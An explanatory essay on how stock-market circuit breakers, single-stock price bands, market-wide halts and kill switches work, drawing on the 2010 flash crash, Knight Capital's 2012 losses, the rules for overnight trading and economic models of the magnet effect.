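# Circuit breakers, trading halts and kill switches as time to correct automated failures

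## Why trading is halted, and what counts as time to correct a failure

A trading halt temporarily stops trading in one security or a whole market. A circuit breaker is a rule that imposes a halt automatically when prices move too far, and a kill switch cuts a single trading firm off from the market while others keep trading. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Two later failures, in 2010 and 2012, involved automated systems and did their damage in less than an hour. The exchanges and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, responded with tighter halts, price limits on single stocks, and kill switches for malfunctioning firms.

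One argument for circuit breakers, trading halts and kill switches is that they give people time to notice and correct a failure. Whether they do is an empirical question. The answer also matters outside finance, because the same idea could apply to other systems that run faster than their supervisors can follow, including infrastructure run by AI. Judging the evidence requires some understanding of how modern markets work and of what would count as time to correct a failure.

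### How an electronic market works

People used to make most trades in US shares face to face on an exchange floor or by telephone. The legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how, over about fifteen years, computers that match buy and sell orders replaced most of that work, while trading spread from each stock's main exchange to many competing venues. An electronic exchange keeps an order book, which is a running list of the offers to buy and sell a security that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book. As the NYSE explains in *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, a limit order to buy executes as soon as a seller accepts its price, unless the sender cancels it first. A market order sets no price and trades at once against the best offers available.

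Suppose the order book for a $40 stock contains offers to buy 300 shares at $40.00, 200 at $39.98 and 500 at $39.90. A market order to sell 400 shares would sell 300 at $40.00 and 100 at $39.98, barely lowering the price. A market order to sell 1,200 shares would fill all three offers and sell the remaining 200 shares at the next highest bid. In 2010 that could be a stub quote, a placeholder bid of perhaps one cent that a dealer posted to meet a duty to show some price and never expected to trade on. *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), the SEC chair's testimony to the Senate, describes a stock that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 on the same day.

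The large order ran out of liquidity. A market is liquid when people can buy or sell a good deal without moving the price much. Much of that liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the spread, which is the gap between the two prices. Their main worry is that someone will trade against an offer whose price is out of date. Citadel (2020) explains that firms need a wider spread when this risk is greater, so they keep cancelling and replacing their orders as conditions change. Some cancel the vast majority of their orders. This liquidity can disappear as quickly as it appeared. Certain market makers have a formal duty to keep quoting in a falling market, but Schapiro noted that some of the fast trading firms that had taken over much of the role had no such duty.

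Programs now do much of this posting, cancelling and trading. According to Schapiro, a firm's program that spots a price discrepancy can generate an enormous volume of orders in microseconds, and an order in one stock can set off trades in other stocks and derivatives within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, between 2 and 3 p.m., US markets processed more than 17 million trades in listed shares, or over 4,700 a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a light coming on. The speed seems to help in ordinary conditions. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) credits algorithmic trading with improving many measures of market quality, but adds that some types may worsen periods of stress.

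### Tight coupling and the recovery window

In *Normal Accidents*, a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow calls two parts of a system tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them (quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*), so that whatever happens to one directly affects the other. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the signs of tight coupling: nobody can delay the process, the steps must follow a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff.

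Coupling is separate from complexity. In Perrow's example, a dam is simple but tightly coupled, so engineers may fully understand a component's failure and still be unable to stop it from causing others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so another lecturer can stand in and a dean can retract a mistaken decision. Perrow thought the dangerous systems were both complex and tightly coupled, because odd interactions confuse the operators and tight coupling leaves them no time to work out what is happening. He counted banking and financial systems among these systems.

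The recovery window is the time in which people can still notice a failure and correct it before its harm is done. At Three Mile Island it was hours long. The operators received misleading indications and made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the core melted. A newcomer grasped the problem about two hours into the accident. Perrow writes that without that insight the whole core could have melted.

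Electronic markets can produce the same confusion without the two hours. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, the Chicago exchange group that runs trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index, reported that on 6 May 2010 the main futures contract fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The spread, a quarter of a point for most of that hour, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. Someone watching the screen would have seen the price change, but working out who was selling and why took far longer. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released their findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

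Designers can loosen coupling, at least in some systems. Perrow's example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from safety engineering, goes further and calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what people can do with such systems. A trading halt is meant to loosen coupling in a similar way, by restoring slack between one trade and the next.

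An automatic halt is also a partial way round a dilemma for which Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. Tightly coupled processes need quick decisions from the centre, yet only people close to the work can make sense of an unexpected interaction. A central rule stops trading before anybody understands the cause, and people at the firms and exchanges can then use the pause to find it. But Perrow also gives reasons to be wary of such devices. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device, and he cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that redundancies may do more harm than good.

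### The two failures behind the rules

On 6 May 2010 share prices were already falling, partly on worries about Greece, when an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, as WatersTechnology reported in *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Fast traders passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth, which the regulators' final report called a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. The fall in futures prices spread to shares. By 2:47 p.m. the Dow Jones index stood 9.16 percent below its previous close, and it then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. It never reached the 10 percent fall that would have halted the whole market, although the futures contract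 had paused automatically for five seconds. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

On 1 August 2012, trading software failed at a single firm, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a technician who left new code off one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market without counting how many shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The firm had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

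Three kinds of device now address failures like these. Price bands keep a single stock or fund from trading outside a moving range around its recent price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of that range. Schapiro described the bands to Marketplace (2011) as "a precursor to the pause". The market-wide circuit breaker halts all US stock and stock-option trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close, currently 7 percent for the first halt. A kill switch blocks a trading firm's new orders and cancels its open ones. Exchanges began installing kill switches within months of Knight's losses, as Markets Media reported in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*.

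### Four tests

Any of these devices can stop trading, but a halt gives people a chance to recover from a failure only if it starts before the harm is done, reaches everywhere the failure can spread, leaves time that people use to correct something, and ends in a safe restart. A halt that fails one of these conditions may still do some good, for instance by capping a loss.

A halt is hard to trigger in time because each bad trade does its harm as soon as it executes. Knight lost roughly $10 million for every minute that the faulty code ran, so its chance to prevent serious losses was shrinking from the first minute. Exchanges can reverse some trades afterwards, but only crudely. After the 2010 crash they cancelled trades in 326 securities, and only those at prices 60 percent or more away from the last price before 2:40 p.m. An investor whose automatic sell order had gone through at half price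 got nothing back. Cancellation also penalised those who had bought during the collapse because, as Schapiro pointed out, they had accepted the risk of a meltdown and then lost their reward for it. Buyers who expect that treatment have less reason to step in next time.

In 2010, too, slowing trading on one exchange did not slow it on the others. The NYSE had its own speed bumps, called liquidity replenishment points. After a sharp move in a stock, they switched the NYSE from automatic to manual trading for a while so that the market maker responsible for the stock could look for more buyers. Other exchanges kept trading the stock at full speed. Some people argued afterwards that sellers' orders simply went elsewhere and that the market as a whole lost liquidity. Others held that the pause drew in buyers who absorbed part of the selling. Schapiro left the dispute open when she testified two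 weeks after the crash, and her testimony does not contain the data to settle it. Either way, a seller in a hurry could avoid the pause by trading on another exchange. The same problem arises between whole markets when a failure starts in futures and spreads to shares.

The requirement that people use the time is the easiest to overlook. During the 2010 futures pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders while no trades took place (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Correction in such a pause may simply mean that a market maker returns or a seller withdraws a mistaken order. At Knight, a technician would have had to find the bad server, and there was time to do so before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails naming an error in the order router, and trading did not begin until 9:30. Nobody acted on the messages, which Knight had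 not designed as alerts and which its staff generally did not read. Once the losses started, the technology team tried to correct the fault, but one of its attempts removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them fail as well. If prices are falling because the news is bad, there is no fault to correct, though a halt may let people take in the news.

Schapiro said the five-minute pauses in the first proposal for single-stock pauses were meant to attract liquidity, establish a reasonable price and let trading resume in an orderly way. Whatever caused the trouble also has to be removed within those five minutes.

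A hypothetical case shows why the restart needs its own test. A broker's program misreads a data feed and starts to dump shares in a fund that tracks an index. The price drops 5 percent, and within two seconds, after only a few trades, a five-minute halt begins. It covers the fund on every exchange, along with futures on the same index. During the halt, the broker's staff identify the program, switch it off and cancel its remaining orders. Meanwhile, market makers withdraw their offers to buy because they are unsure what the fund is worth while nothing is trading, and nervous holders queue market orders to sell. The exchange reopens on schedule and matches those orders against a few very low bids, so the fund starts trading 30 percent down. That price triggers stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, and the fund falls further. Investors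 who had nothing to do with the original error lose more than the faulty program would have cost them. An inquiry that checked only how fast the halt began, what it covered and whether the broker found the fault would record it as a success.

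## How price bands and market-wide halts work

The rules for price bands and the market-wide circuit breaker determine when a halt starts, what it covers and how trading restarts, but not whether anyone corrects anything during the halt.

### The bands around a single stock

The limit up-limit down (LULD) plan is a joint rulebook of the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which also oversees off-exchange trading. According to the SEC, the exchanges filed it in April 2011 to replace a pilot programme that paused trading in volatile stocks. They began to apply it in April 2013, and it became permanent in 2019.

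The bands are calculated from a reference price, which NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* defines as the average price of all eligible trades in the preceding five minutes. A trade of 100 shares counts as much as one of 10,000. The consolidated tape, the central data feed that collects US quotes and trades, recalculates the average continuously. It changes the reference price only when the average has moved at least 1 percent away from it, and then keeps the new one for at least 30 seconds. If there are no trades for five minutes, the old reference price stays. The first reference price of the day is normally the opening price on the stock's primary listing exchange, which also runs the stock's auctions and declares its pauses.

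The width of the bands depends on the security, its previous closing price and the time of day. Tier 1 consists of the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, together with the more heavily traded exchange-traded products (ETPs), which are funds and similar securities that trade like stocks. Everything else is in Tier 2, including all ETPs that use leverage to multiply the moves of an index. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the widths now in force:

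| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Last 25 minutes of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% | Tier 1 doubles to 10%, Tier 2 stays at 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% | Both double to 40% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | Same as Tier 1 | Both double |

The bands used to be twice as wide in the first 15 minutes too. The exchanges asked the SEC to end this, and the change took effect in February 2020.

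### From the band to the pause

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $100 has bands at $95 and $105. Every venue that trades it, whether or not it is an exchange, must have procedures to prevent trades outside them. The bands can prevent bad trades even before a pause begins. In the earlier example of the $40 stock with only a one-cent stub quote below its real bids, a large market order fills against the real bids and then stops, because the stub quote is below the lower band of $38 and the tape marks it as non-executable. Depending on the exchange's rules, the broker gets the unsold shares back or the exchange offers them at $38.

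If sellers offer the $100 stock at the lower band of $95 and buyers don't take all the shares, the stock enters a limit state. The bands stop moving, but trades can still take place within them. If buyers take or sellers cancel all the remaining offers at the band within 15 seconds, the tape calculates new bands and trading continues. Otherwise, the listing exchange declares a trading pause of at least five minutes. The same process applies when buyers bid $105, the upper band.

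Fifteen seconds is too short for a person to find a software fault, but long enough for a trading program to buy a cheap stock or for a firm's automatic controls to withdraw a mistaken order. Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or roughly one pause for every nine limit states, though its figures do not show how many limit states ended through purchases and how many through cancellations. About 65 percent of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which make up 41 percent of all securities. The thousand or so companies in Tier 1 together averaged fewer than one pause a day.

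A stock can also become impossible to sell immediately without entering a limit state. If the best bid for the $100 stock is $94 and the best offer is $99, nobody can sell immediately, but no limit state begins because no offer rests on the band. Under the plan, this is a straddle state. The listing exchange may pause trading if it looks abnormal, but does not have to. The committee counted more than a million straddle states in 2025 but gives them little weight because it attributes most of them to wide quotes at the start of the day. That explanation fits its counts only partly, since 59 percent came after 9:45 a.m. and before the last 25 minutes of trading.

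### How fast a price has to fall

Because the reference price follows the market, the bands respond to the speed of a fall and not to its size. Let the $100 stock fall by a constant *f* percent a minute. If trades are spread evenly over time, the five-minute average is close to the price of two and a half minutes earlier, so it stands about 2.5 × *f* percent above the current price. The lower band is 5 percent below the reference price. The price therefore reaches the band when

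2.5 × *f* = 5, or *f* = 2 percent a minute.

The reference price can also lag the average by almost 1 percent, because it changes only once the average has moved that far. With that lag, the condition is 2.5 × *f* + 1 = 5, which gives 1.6 percent a minute. A steady fall therefore has to run at roughly 1.6 to 2 percent a minute to cause a pause.

A stock that falls from $100 at $3 a minute reaches $95 after 100 seconds. The average is still $99.17, so the reference price has not moved and the limit state begins. At 2 percent a minute, the stock takes about three minutes to enter a limit state. At 1 percent a minute, it never does, even though it loses about 26 percent in half an hour and 45 percent in an hour. Most Tier 2 stocks have 10 percent bands, so they have to fall about 3.5 to 4 percent a minute to enter a limit state.

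The arithmetic assumes that trades arrive evenly, that the price falls smoothly, that the best offer stays level with the last trade and that the tape has no delay. In practice, trading usually speeds up in a sell-off, which gives the latest and lowest prices more weight in the average. The reference price then follows the stock more closely, so the stock can fall somewhat faster without a pause. But a slide that averages 1 percent a minute may include a sudden drop that reaches the band.

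The exchanges meant the bands to move with a stock's price. According to the plan's preamble, the pauses are there "to accommodate more fundamental price moves", and a price that drifts down for an hour may be responding to bad news. But a faulty program can cause the same kind of drift. One that steadily sells a little too much can take a stock down by a third without tripping a pause, and one that repeatedly buys high and sells low can ruin its owner without moving any price far. The LULD plan is therefore well suited to halting a sudden collapse before the harm is done, but poorly suited to halting a slow one in time.

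### How a paused stock reopens

During a pause the listing exchange collects orders for a reopening auction, which matches them all at a single price. Suppose holders of the $100 stock want to sell 20,000 shares at any price. Buyers have bid for 5,000 shares at up to $96, 10,000 at up to $94 and another 10,000 at up to $93. The price has to fall to $93 before there are enough bids for all 20,000 shares, so every trade takes place at $93, even for the bidder who was willing to pay $96. If one more buyer had bid for 5,000 shares at $94 during the pause, the price would have been $94. The sellers therefore get a better price only if the five minutes bring in more bids.

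The $93 then becomes the new reference price, with bands at $88.35 and $97.65. The plan exempts the auction from the bands, so the reopening price can lie outside the old ones. The listing exchanges instead apply auction collars, which limit how far the reopening price can be from a reference price. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017) explains that the listing exchange extends the pause if it cannot find a price within set limits. Other venues must wait until it has reopened the stock and the tape has sent out new bands. The exchanges made these changes after a day of repeated pauses in August 2015. The summary on the LULD Plan website still describes the earlier rules, under which all markets could resume after one five-minute extension.

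The plan does not limit the number of pauses, so a stock can fall 5 percent, pause, reopen and fall again. If a pause is still running in the last ten minutes of the day, the listing exchange goes straight to its closing auction.

A pause applies on every venue that trades the stock, unlike the NYSE's own speed bumps in 2010, but it does not extend to related securities. The plan excludes options, and a fund can pause while the shares it holds keep trading, or the other way round. Anyone who uses the price of one to value the other then has only one current price.

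### From the index to a market-wide halt

The market-wide circuit breaker has three levels. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent (Level 1) or 13 percent (Level 2) from the previous close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 percent (Level 3) stops trading for the rest of the day. Each day the exchanges convert the percentages into index points. If the index closes at 6,000, the next day's levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

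This reference point does not move during the day, so a slow decline can still trigger a market-wide halt, whereas a single stock can fall slowly without triggering one. An index falling 1 percent a minute reaches Level 1 in a little over seven minutes. The disadvantage is that the index has further to fall if it has risen earlier in the day. If it is up 3 percent at noon, it has to drop by nearly 10 percent before trading stops.

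S&P Dow Jones Indices recalculates the index during the day from trades in the member stocks. When the index touches 5,580, the tape sends out a breach message, then halt messages for all listed securities, which numbered more than 9,000 in 2020. According to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020), every exchange then stops trading all securities, FINRA halts off-exchange trading, and the options exchanges stop when the halt messages reach them.

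According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the NYSE opens a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses when a market-wide halt looks likely. CME does not subscribe to the tape, so its staff halt index futures by hand when they hear the halt announced on the call. In March 2020 that took about a minute. This delay affects how far a halt reaches, because the 2010 crash spread from futures to shares, and a minute was a long time at the speed of trading that day.

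Exchanges differ in what they let traders do during the 15-minute halt. Nasdaq keeps open orders unless the customer cancels them, and publishes the imbalance between buying and selling interest throughout the halt. In March 2020, three of the four Cboe exchanges queued new orders, while the fourth rejected them in its own listings until five minutes before the halt ended. A firm with a faulty program would mainly want to cancel its orders, which exchanges generally allow. Some also cancel a member's open orders automatically if the member has chosen that setting.

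Trading then resumes one stock at a time. Each listing exchange runs reopening auctions for its own stocks, and the other exchanges restart trading in a stock once its auction is over and they have received its new price bands. If the auction has not taken place 15 minutes after the halt ends, FINRA may let brokers trade the stock off-exchange, provided another exchange is already trading it. Index futures now restart five minutes before shares, a change CME made after March 2020 to give share traders a reference price.

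A Level 3 halt ends the next morning, when the exchanges send resume messages between 3:35 and 4:00 a.m. and then open as usual. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, FINRA and industry advisers, describes how preparations for a first test in June 2019 revealed that the listing exchanges had different plans for the morning after a Level 3 halt. They adopted a common procedure in March 2020, almost 32 years after the first market-wide rules.

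Levels 1 and 2 can halt the market only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can do so only once a day. The 3:25 cutoff protects the close. A halt that began at 3:24 would end at 3:39 and leave about 20 minutes to reopen thousands of stocks before trading finishes at 4:00. As a result, only a 20 percent fall stops the market in the last 35 minutes. The once-a-day rule prevents repeated halts when the index hovers around 5,580. But after the first halt, the index can fall from 5,580 almost to 5,220 without another one, even if the cause of the first halt persists.

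### Why the thresholds are where they are

The exchanges have found it hard to set thresholds that are neither too easy nor too hard to reach. Their first rule, in 1988, was based on points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. The Dow was a little over 2,100 that autumn, so 250 points was about 12 percent. By early 1997 the index had more than tripled, and a 250-point fall was an ordinary bad day. The exchanges had halved the length of the halts in 1996, and they now raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which were still only about 5 and 8 percent of the index.

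The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, during the Asian financial crisis. At about 2:35 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes. This triggered a one-hour halt at 3:30, which ended trading for the day. The Dow finished 7.2 percent lower and regained well over half of the loss the next day. There was no faulty program to find and switch off during the halts. The rule had closed the market early over a much smaller decline than its designers had in mind nine years before. The speed of the second fall also raised the suspicion of a magnet effect, in which traders rush their orders as a halt approaches and so make the halt more likely.

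In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages so that the triggers would keep up with the market. The new levels were 10, 20 and 30 percent of the Dow, converted into points once a quarter. This fixed the 1997 problem of triggers that were too easy to reach, but the new ones proved too hard to reach. In the next severe test, on 6 May 2010, the Dow's fall ended just short of the first level. That level had also stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., a quarter of an hour before the low, so even a 10 percent fall at that time would not have halted trading.

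The current rule dates from 2012, when the exchanges and FINRA responded to that day by cutting the levels to 7, 13 and 20 percent and replacing the Dow with the much broader S&P 500. They also began resetting the triggers daily, shortened the first two halts to 15 minutes and moved the afternoon cutoff to 3:25. They adopted the changes as a pilot and made them permanent after the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first level to 5 percent but decided against it because the industry had earlier used triggers that were too low. Any threshold is a compromise, because a low one stops the market on days when prices are simply reacting to news and a high one may not trip until most of the harm is done.

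### Trading through the night

All of these protections date from a time when US exchanges closed at night. CNA reports in *Wall Street's 23-hour trading day opens new opportunities for Asian investors* that Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X plan to open from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., starting on Sunday 6 December 2026. Some private trading platforms already operate at those hours, but they account for only about 0.8 percent of the dollar value of US share trading, according to SEC staff data that Gupta cites in *23×5 trading begins Dec 6*.

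The LULD plan would not work well in such a thin overnight market. *Roundtable Building the Roadmap to 24.7 Trading Debrief* (2026), from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, reports that about 100 securities account for about 90 percent of overnight volume. Only 174 stocks traded every night over a five-month period, and their spreads were about three times as wide as in the daytime. For most stocks, a five-minute average would include few trades or none, and a reopening auction would attract hardly any orders. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), which reports a poll of that exchange's members, suggests that a moving reference price might help only a handful of the more liquid stocks.

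The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets up a simpler system for overnight trading, with price bands that stay fixed all night. The listing exchange takes the official closing price and the price of the last sale of at least a standard lot as of 7:45 p.m. It sets the lower band 20 percent below the lower of the two and the upper band 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closes at $100 and is trading at $104 at 7:45, it can trade between $80 and $124.80 overnight. For a leveraged ETP, the exchange multiplies the 20 percent by the fund's leverage.

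Lower-priced stocks can move by a larger percentage. For any stock that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price, so a $10 stock can move 30 percent either way. A stock that closed below $3 effectively has no lower limit.

When a stock reaches an overnight band, it cannot trade beyond the band, but trading does not pause. The listing exchange may halt the stock, for instance if traders keep sending orders outside the bands. The halt lasts until the night session ends, and exchanges reject orders during it. The SEC reasons that the stock can then resume when there is likely to be more liquidity. Compared with the daytime rule, such a halt gives people hours to deal with a fault and avoids reopening the stock in an almost empty market. But someone at the exchange has to decide to halt the stock, and until then a faulty program can trade anywhere within a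 range 40 percent wide.

The exchanges regard this as a first phase and will propose permanent rules after gathering evidence from the new sessions. They deliberately left a gap between the end of the overnight bands at 4 a.m. and the start of the daytime bands at 9:30 a.m., so that prices can respond freely to company news before the regular session. The hours from 4 to 8 p.m. have no LULD bands either.

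The new system covers individual stocks only. Levels 1 and 2 of the market-wide rule still apply only from 9:30 a.m., so a general collapse at 2 a.m. would not trigger either until then. Index futures have their own overnight limits, which CME widened from 5 to 7 percent in October 2020. If bad news hit overnight, S&P 500 futures could reach their limit at 7 percent down while the shares in the index kept falling towards 20 percent down. Investors who could no longer sell futures to protect themselves might then sell the shares instead.

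## What models and laboratory markets predict about halts

Traders know the rules of a halt in advance, so they can change their behavior before one begins as well as during it. Trading records rarely show how much this affects the market, because market-wide halts are rare and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without one. Economists have therefore studied halts in mathematical models, laboratory markets where volunteers trade for small sums, and computer simulations. According to an overview by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, halts do harm in most of the models because prices can no longer reflect all the available information, but in a few they have benefits.

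### Why a pause might bring buyers back

The theoretical case for halts starts with people who would like to buy during a crash but are afraid to. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) presents two models in which the mechanics of trading can themselves lead to a crash. Neither a market order nor a limit order lets a buyer account for everything she would want to know, such as how many other people are trying to sell. Normally this hardly matters, because the price barely moves between sending an order and trading. But when a very large volume of selling arrives, buyers have little idea what price they will get, which the paper calls transactional risk.

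As a hypothetical example of how much uncertainty about the trade price could matter, suppose an investor thinks a share trading at $90 is worth $95, give or take $5. A standard rule in finance has a cautious investor buy in proportion to the expected profit divided by its variance, which is the square of the typical error. If she is certain to pay $90, her expected profit is $5 and the variance is 5² = 25. Suppose she then buys 1,000 shares. If the price she pays could easily turn out $10 higher or lower, the variance rises to 5² + 10² = 125, so she buys only 200. She would buy all 1,000 only if her expected profit rose to $25, which means an expected price of $70. That is $20 lower than if she were certain of the price, though her estimate of the share's value is the same.

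A halt can remove much of that uncertainty. Traders have time to learn how far selling exceeds buying, and the reopening auction then gives every buyer the same price. Greenwald and Stein claim this benefit only for circuit breakers that are "properly designed and implemented". The problem they describe is serious only when selling volume is very large. If an exchange published no order imbalance during the pause, buyers would be about as uncertain as before.

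This argument concerns whether people use the time a halt gives them and whether the restart is safe. Here, correction means buyers returning, which requires some people to believe the price is too low. This offers no protection against a program still selling when the market reopens.

Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, tested the related idea that halts give investors a "cooling-off" period. In their laboratory market, people feared a future shortage of buyers. Each investor had a reason to sell before the others did, even though waiting would have taught them whether the danger was real. When investors had good information, a halt could leave the group better off by giving them time to learn the true state of the market. Traders may not get good information during a real pause. For example, a five-minute pause on 6 May 2010 could have shown them the size of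 the imbalance but not its cause.

### How a halt can pull prices towards it

Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) made the main theoretical case against halts, which is also the reasoning behind the magnet effect. People who need to trade may fear that a halt will lock them out, so they trade earlier. This can make prices more variable and exaggerate the move that the rule was supposed to dampen.

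Suppose a share closed at $100 yesterday, trades at $94.50 now, and will be halted if it falls to $93. Ten funds each need to sell 20,000 shares today. Every 100,000 shares they sell together push the price down by $1, and the price recovers within an hour as new buyers arrive. If there were no halt to worry about, each fund would sell half its shares now and half in an hour. The price would dip twice to $93.50 and never reach $93.

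Now suppose the funds worry about a halt. After the first round of sales the price is $93.50. A fund can sell its remaining 10,000 shares immediately for about $93.50 each, or wait an hour and get $94 on average. If trading halts before then, it expects to get only $89 when the market reopens. Let *p* be the probability of a halt. Waiting gains $0.50 a share with probability 1 − *p* and loses $4.50 with probability *p*, so the fund should sell immediately if

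4.50 × *p* > 0.50 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 10 percent.

If all ten funds put the chance of a halt at 15 percent, they all sell at once. The price falls to $93 after 150,000 shares, and the halt begins with 50,000 shares unsold. If they all put the chance at 5 percent, they wait and there is no halt. The outcome depends on what each fund expects the others to do, so a halt can happen without any news about the company.

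*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares the rush to trade before a halt to a run on a bank. In its model, a badly set trigger may cause a run. This magnet effect complicates the test of whether a halt starts before the harm is done, because it makes the halt start sooner, but the rule itself causes part of the harm that comes first.

Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a large, liquid market and a smaller satellite. As traders move some of their business to the satellite, prices become steadier in the large market and more variable in the small one. Someone who looked only at the main exchange might credit the rule with calming the market. So even a halt that covers every market may, before it starts, push trading into places less able to absorb it.

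### The magnet effect among calm investors

The funds in the example above are nervous and pressed for time, but Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect in a model without any panic, private information or trading frictions. According to MIT Sloan, Chen wanted to understand why China's market-wide halts had failed within days in 2016. A 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang with the same title gives the numerical calculations.

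The model has a single stock, a riskless bond and two groups of investors who disagree about the stock's prospects. The majority hold 90 percent of the wealth and judge the prospects correctly. The pessimists hold the other 10 percent and expect the stock's underlying value to drift down by about 2 percent over the day. The majority borrow to buy extra shares, and the pessimists sell short. The market is turbulent, with news typically moving the underlying value by 3 percent a day. If the price falls 5 percent from the opening, trading stops until the end of the day.

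While the market is open, investors who have borrowed can limit their losses by selling a few shares at a time. Once trading stops, nobody can sell, and bad news could wipe out anyone with a loan. The investors in the model never accept a risk of losing everything, so nobody holds a borrowed or short position when the halt begins. The pessimists must then be willing to put all their wealth into the stock, which they will do only at a price they consider fair. The price therefore drops to their valuation, however little of the wealth they own.

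The size of that drop follows from the model's formulas. A quarter of the way through the day, three quarters of the expected 2 percent decline is still to come, so the pessimists value the stock 1.5 percent below the majority, at $98.50 against $100. Without a halt, the price is a weighted average of the two valuations:

price = 1 ÷ (majority's share of wealth ÷ 100 + pessimists' share ÷ 98.50).

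By the time the price has fallen to the trigger, losses on borrowed shares have reduced the majority's portion of wealth to about 80 percent. The formula then gives a price of $99.70. With the halt rule, the price is $98.50, 1.2 percent lower, the largest gap the draft reports for that time of day. Three quarters of the way through the day, the gap is at most 0.3 percent.

The rule changes volatility much more than it changes the price. Early in the day, volatility reaches 6 percent at the trigger, compared with about 3 percent without the rule. Late in the day, it reaches 4.5 percent. Bad news near the trigger lowers the value of the stock and also brings the closure nearer, so the majority cut their borrowing and the price falls further.

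Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the increase in the probability that the price reaches the trigger within a given time, compared with a market that has no halts. The increase is negligible when the price is far from the trigger and grows as the price gets closer. Very near the trigger it shrinks again, because the price would almost certainly reach the trigger even without halts. As a rough illustration, a price that moves at random and starts 1 percent above the trigger has about a 23 percent chance of hitting it in the next half hour if volatility is 3 percent a day, and about a 42 percent chance if volatility is 4.5 percent.

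A regulator who chooses a threshold using data from a period without halts will underestimate how often the trigger would stop the market, and the error grows as the trigger gets tighter. For example, if 5 percent falls were rare in those data, a 5 percent trigger would still stop the market more often than such falls occurred.

Halts also have some benefits in the same model. They reduce the number of days with price swings above 6.5 percent, although they add days with swings of 4.5 to 6.5 percent. Fewer extreme swings could spare some borrowers from forced sales. The closure also stops people with mistaken beliefs from betting on them for the rest of the day. The draft presents halts mainly as harmful to welfare, but the published version finds that they can raise or lower overall welfare.

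In the main version of the model, the stock's value could fall by any amount in any period, however short, so even a tiny loan is dangerous during a closure. The draft also includes a version that divides the day into 500 steps, in which the value can at most roughly halve, so investors can keep modest loans through a halt. When the optimistic group owns 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, halts still lower prices and raise volatility by similar amounts. At 90 percent, the share behind the figures above, halts instead raise the price and lower volatility. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how wealth is divided between the groups, which a regulator can hardly measure during a crash.

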